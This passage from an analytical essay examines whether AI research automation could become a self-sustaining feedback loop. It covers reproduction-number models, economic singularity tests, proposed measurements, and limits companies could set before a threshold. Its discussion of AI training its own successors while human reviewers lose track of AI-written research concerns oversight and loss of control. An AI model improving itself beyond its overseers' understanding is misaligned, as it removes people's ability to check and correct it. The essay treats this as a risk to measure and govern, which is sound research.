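Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies with investors to please have a reason to exaggerate, and that believers tend to leave universities for those companies. Academics can face the opposite pressure, since one PhD student said that those who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots.

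Companies now publish their own dates. In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. It announced in September that it had met the first goal, one of the few predictions here that anyone has scored as met. However, OpenAI itself decided what counted as an intern and judged the result. In October its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which may or may not be enough for a useful intern. The 2028 goal is still open.

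Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He described the test to Axios for *Behind the Curtain* as telling a system to make a better version of itself and having it do so without help. This prediction is easier to check than most of its kind, but it could come true even if each successor took more time and computing power to produce than the last and brought a smaller improvement.

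## How to tell a self-sustaining threshold from a trend

Rapid progress may sustain itself, or it may depend on people adding more money and effort every year. The distinction matters less for longevity escape velocity (LEV), because its threshold is a rate of progress. If death rates at older ages were falling by 9% a year, medicine would be at escape velocity for as long as that lasted, whatever the cause. For AI, the threshold depends on the strength of a feedback loop, which the speed of progress doesn't measure.

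### Fast below the threshold, slow above it

Burtsev's model of August 2026 illustrates how little speed can say about feedback. Its reproduction number has three parts:

reproduction number = (share of gains kept × boost to later research) / rate at which research gets harder

The share of gains kept is the fraction of AI's potential contribution that reaches the next model after review, testing and training. Suppose a step forward in capability could make later research 30% more productive, but staff can't check the AI's code quickly enough and half of this is lost, leaving a boost of 15%. If the same step also uses up easy ideas, which makes research 20% less productive, the reproduction number is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75, and each gain leads to a smaller one. A company that reviewed code fast enough to keep 80% of the potential boost would have a reproduction number of 1.2, so it could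 cross the threshold without a better model.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback on a scale where today's AI is 0 and the limit of the current research approach is 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence at valuable work, is 0.5, and superintelligence is 0.8. The table shows two of the scenarios and a baseline without feedback. The peak values follow from Burtsev's formula.

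| Scenario | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nobody has measured these parameters, so their values are illustrative. Burtsev set the baseline to fit expert surveys and chose the other values to produce different kinds of outcome.

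In the middle scenario, the reproduction number is above 1 only between about 0.11 and 0.30 on the scale, well before AGI. Progress from AGI to superintelligence is entirely below the threshold, yet it takes 12 years instead of 72. Each new gain leads to a smaller one, but existing AI continues to speed up research.

Progress can also be slow above the threshold. An extra gain takes a full development cycle to improve research, and it can grow by a factor of at most the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a six-month cycle, the gain takes at least 3.6 years to double. More chips and researchers bring growth closer to this maximum rate, but they can't raise the maximum unless they also shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

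A period with a reproduction number above 1 can also end. In the model, research keeps getting harder as capability approaches the limit of the current approach, until the reproduction number falls below 1. A new way of building AI could then raise the limit and start another such period. But the first period may end too late to matter much. In the rapid scenario, the reproduction number stays above 1 until capability reaches about 0.87 on the scale, which is past superintelligence.

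### Nordhaus's tests

If speed isn't a reliable way to judge AI progress, its effects on the economy might be. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed seven tests using American data. He defined the "Singularity" as a point at which rapid growth in computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply, and for his calculations he set it at growth of 20% a year.

His model depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, computers take over more and more of production, and growth speeds up. If it doesn't, labour, energy and materials still limit what the economy can produce, even if computing becomes almost free.

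The table compares his results with the 1 July 2026 results from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators and builds partly on a revised list of tests that Nordhaus published in 2021.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2015 | Stanford tracker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to industries with fast productivity growth | No | Not included |
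| Productivity growth accelerates | No | Neutral |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, by about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | No, the yearly fall slowed from 1.5% to 0.5% | Not included |
| Capital grows much faster than output | No, it grew slightly more slowly | Left out as ambiguous |
| Information technology and research make up a rising share of capital | Yes, but the share was still small | Strong for software and research, mild for computing equipment |
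| Wage growth accelerates | No, it slowed from 2.0% to 1.1% a year | Not included |

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. He extrapolated the two positive trends and found that they would take about a century or more to reach the necessary level. But he extended them at roughly their past pace, so his dates can't show whether an acceleration is coming.

The tracker doesn't show decisive evidence of an economic transformation either. It rates two indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. A series counts as strong evidence if it ends up higher than at least 95% of simulations in which its earlier trend stopped in 2010. A series can therefore earn the rating by continuing to rise at its old pace, as capital's share of income has done. That is evidence of a lasting trend, which in this case began long before AI could do research.

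They also have a good reason for leaving out the ratio of capital to output. The ratio might rise if computers and data centres multiply before they raise output much, but it might fall if each unit of capital produces far more in a fully automated economy. Nordhaus's negative result on this test is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

Recent productivity figures are just as hard to interpret. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, but cautioned that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm a trend (Fortune, 2026). An Economist article, reprinted as The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, puts growth in the same year at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. It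 also cites an estimate that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of growth in output in the first half of 2025. Such investment reflects how much companies spend on AI rather than how much AI produces.

Governments already rely on the more hopeful reading. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that the Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity gain to its main forecast in February 2026, before the data had confirmed it.

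Even a clear economic boom would not show that AI research sustains itself. Robin Hanson points out in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model, although the rate of innovation never changes, because improving capital replaces labour, without any AI improving AI. The loop of AI improving AI could also be well above its threshold before economic statistics showed anything unusual. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making algorithms more efficient, while the abilities that matter to most businesses improve slowly.

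### Holding outside inputs fixed

A more direct test is to hold people, chips and other outside inputs fixed and see whether progress still speeds up. No company will freeze its budget for this, but shortages of electricity or money may slow the growth in computing power. If models then kept improving faster and faster, that would be strong evidence for the loop. If progress slowed along with computing growth, the loop would look much weaker, although companies might take a few years to use up what they had learned from earlier experiments.

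Researchers don't have to wait for a shortage. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose 2025 estimates of r for training language models were the highest relative to their uncertainty, think that better experiments would now teach more than further analysis of the same historical data. They propose three:

- Give researchers different computing budgets at random and compare how many useful algorithms each group finds.
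- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones.
- Vary algorithms and training data separately, to find out how much past software progress came from better data.

The first experiment could change the forecast most. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading companies. If it contributes to research in the same proportion and its supply stops growing, r falls to a third of its former value. That would reduce their central estimate from 1.9 to about 0.6, well below the threshold. Whitfill and Wu made two estimates of how easily labour replaces computing power and got opposite results, so historical data can't settle the question.

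The second experiment would show how far small runs can make up for the shortage. Checking their results at full scale requires a training run that few organisations can afford. The third experiment matters because AI that writes better algorithms may not produce better data.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions of the experiment. Companies could vary the amount of AI labour that teams receive instead of the number of people, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Suppose that managers expected a gain of 10% from doubling either input but 80% from doubling both. Labour and chips would then be poor substitutes for each other, and a million automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would achieve much less than one would expect from their number. Managers can misjudge this, as programmers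 misjudged how much AI helped them, so their answers would be a starting point for a real experiment.

### Measuring the gain over successive generations

Researchers can also track the strength of the loop from one generation of models to the next. Burtsev argues that the most informative sign is whether each increase in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next one. He measures this ability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, at constant prices so that cheaper chips aren't mistaken for better AI.

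Cunningham and colleagues consider tracking the loop's strength, and extrapolating when it might cross 1, arguably the most important empirical work on the question. Their first estimate was that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had added about 9% to research productivity, compared with the 15% needed. They also propose an indirect measurement based on company budgets:

extra research per ECI point ≈ value of a point × share of research spending that goes to running AI

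The value of a point is how much extra AI labour would be as useful as a model one point better. Earlier work on the trade-off between training a model and running it implies a value of 0.15 to 0.3, which means that improving the model by a point is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of it.

At the top of that range, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold, and at the bottom, all of it. This calculation assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently, and the estimate of a point's value combines two older studies of different tasks. Still, it expresses the threshold as a share of spending that any AI company could look up in its accounts, though none has published its figure.

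*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which would help fill the gap. Companies would report how they divide computing power between research activities, what share of research spending goes to computing, how many researchers they employ and how those researchers spend their time. They would also report how much less computing power a model needs each year to reach the same score. Most of the other metrics concern whether people can still supervise the research, for example how many errors in AI-written code get through review.

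Each of these figures is ambiguous alone. A rising share of spending on computing could mean that AI is replacing researchers, or that chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading them together. If efficiency improved faster every year while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments stayed flat, the acceleration would be hard to explain without a strong feedback loop.

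Measurements inside one company could still miss a feedback loop that runs through several. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but in Burtsev's model the pair would, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Public reports from all the leading companies would therefore be more useful than a detailed report from one.

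### Finding the slowest link

A loop can look strong for a while because one part of it is improving very quickly, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If two steps each use half the computing power in a training run and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the run still needs about half as much computing power as before. An observer should therefore ask which step has improved least.

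Tadepalli's simulations suggest looking first at the rate of efficiency progress. Efficiency was usually the weaker of the two conditions for an explosion, and learning its true rate of progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

Estimates of that rate differ widely. One estimate is that the computing power needed to run openly available models at a fixed level of performance has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only training improvements that help small and large models equally, implies a gain of about 9% a year. AI companies could narrow the range by running their old and new models on the same tasks and publishing the computing power each used.

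### Comparing the cases

A forecast is much easier to test if it names the quantity that must cross the threshold, gives its present value and explains why it should keep rising. Predictions of "recursive self-improvement" often do none of this. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill point out that people use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research, for growth faster than exponential, and for AI that improves itself without human help. Recursive self-improvement has already happened under the first definition, and under the third it could happen without any acceleration.

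The table applies the same questions to the four main cases.

| | Chicago pile | World population | Ageing | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of threshold | Reproduction | Returns | Race | Returns, equivalent to reproduction in Burtsev's model |
| What opposes progress | Neutrons escape or other atoms absorb them | People have fewer children | Risk of death rises with age, and remaining damage may be harder to repair | Ideas get harder to find, and chips or human labour may run short |
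| Has anyone measured the critical quantity? | Yes, before the crossing | Only by fitting curves to past totals | Yes, from death rates | Only roughly and indirectly |
| Latest value | k of about 1.0006 in December 1942; threshold 1 | Exponent p near 0 since 1963; threshold 1 | Death rates fell 0.7–2.4% a year in Western Europe in the 2010s; threshold about 9% | About 9% more research per ECI point; threshold about 15% |
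| What would count against the claim | Neutron count levels off with the control rods out | Growth rate falls as population rises, which has happened | New therapies reach most patients but death rates fall no faster | Each ECI point adds no more to research as AI takes over more of the work |

For population, we can estimate the exponent by comparing 1963 with 2026. The population grew about 2.6-fold, but it now gains roughly 70 million people a year, about as many as in 1963. The yearly gain therefore no longer seems to rise with population, whereas in the doomsday formula it rises with the square of the population.

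The present speed of progress against ageing is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence of whether future therapies could be much better. Experiments on mammals could test that sooner. Researchers would give middle-aged mice one treatment, wait until the survivors had outlived untreated mice, and then give a new treatment to a random half of them. The result would support LEV if the second treatment added at least as many months as the first, and a third did the same. It would support Weinstein's view that every extension reveals further problems if each new treatment worked well in middle-aged mice but added less and less in the very old survivors. Similar results in longer-lived mammals, such as dogs, would be more convincing, since de Grey's argument depends on having years between treatments.

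In people, the first result to look for is a randomised trial in which a drug aimed at ageing reduces deaths from several unrelated causes, such as cancer, heart disease and infections. A drug that prevented only heart attacks could save many lives without slowing ageing. The second would be a trial showing that people who had already benefited from one such therapy gained as much again from a later one.

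National death rates would provide the final test. If they fell by 9% a year, they would be about 38% lower after five years, compared with 7% at the recent pace of 1.4% a year for people aged 75 to 84. That difference would be easy to detect. But a single very good drug could also cause a 38% fall as it reached more patients, and the improvement would then stop. LEV would require death rates to keep falling by 9% a year after nearly everyone who could benefit from the first therapy had received it.

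### Acting before the threshold

Waiting for the results of such tests could leave too little time to act. This is a minor problem for ageing, because a therapy that delays disease is worth developing whether or not LEV follows. It is more serious for AI. In Burtsev's rapid scenario, AGI leads to superintelligence in less than six months, or about one development cycle. Anthropic writes that AI capable of building its own successor is not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are ready. The note for METR finds no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks that might stop an acceleration, so it cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

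Researchers can measure a feedback loop before it becomes self-sustaining. Fermi's group estimated the neutron multiplication factor, k, from small piles long before the full pile could run. AI companies could likewise estimate how much each new model adds to research while the total is still below the threshold. A rising series of estimates would give some warning even if each one was imprecise.

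The warning might still be short. A new model could strengthen the loop suddenly, and companies may use it internally for months before outsiders learn of it. One of the main methods, used by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. This is valid only while efficiency grows at a roughly steady rate, so the method would become unreliable if AI began to improve itself much faster, just when governments most needed it. That is a reason to collect the data now, before any acceleration begins.

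Measurements also have to lead to decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish figures on their researchers' productivity and use of agents, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither company has proposed values at which those figures would trigger limits. The figures also don't cover whether staff still understand the research that AI does for them. A company could agree on limits in advance. For example, once the estimated strength of the loop passes 0.8, it could require an outside review before using a new model for research. It would then not have to argue about what the number means while under pressure to release its next model.

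In Tadepalli's model, holding r for efficiency at or below 1 prevents an explosion, however quickly AI learns to do new tasks. How strict a limit would have to be therefore depends on how far r is above 1. It would have to fall by about 6% from the central estimate of 1.07, or by 60% from 2.52, the top of the range.
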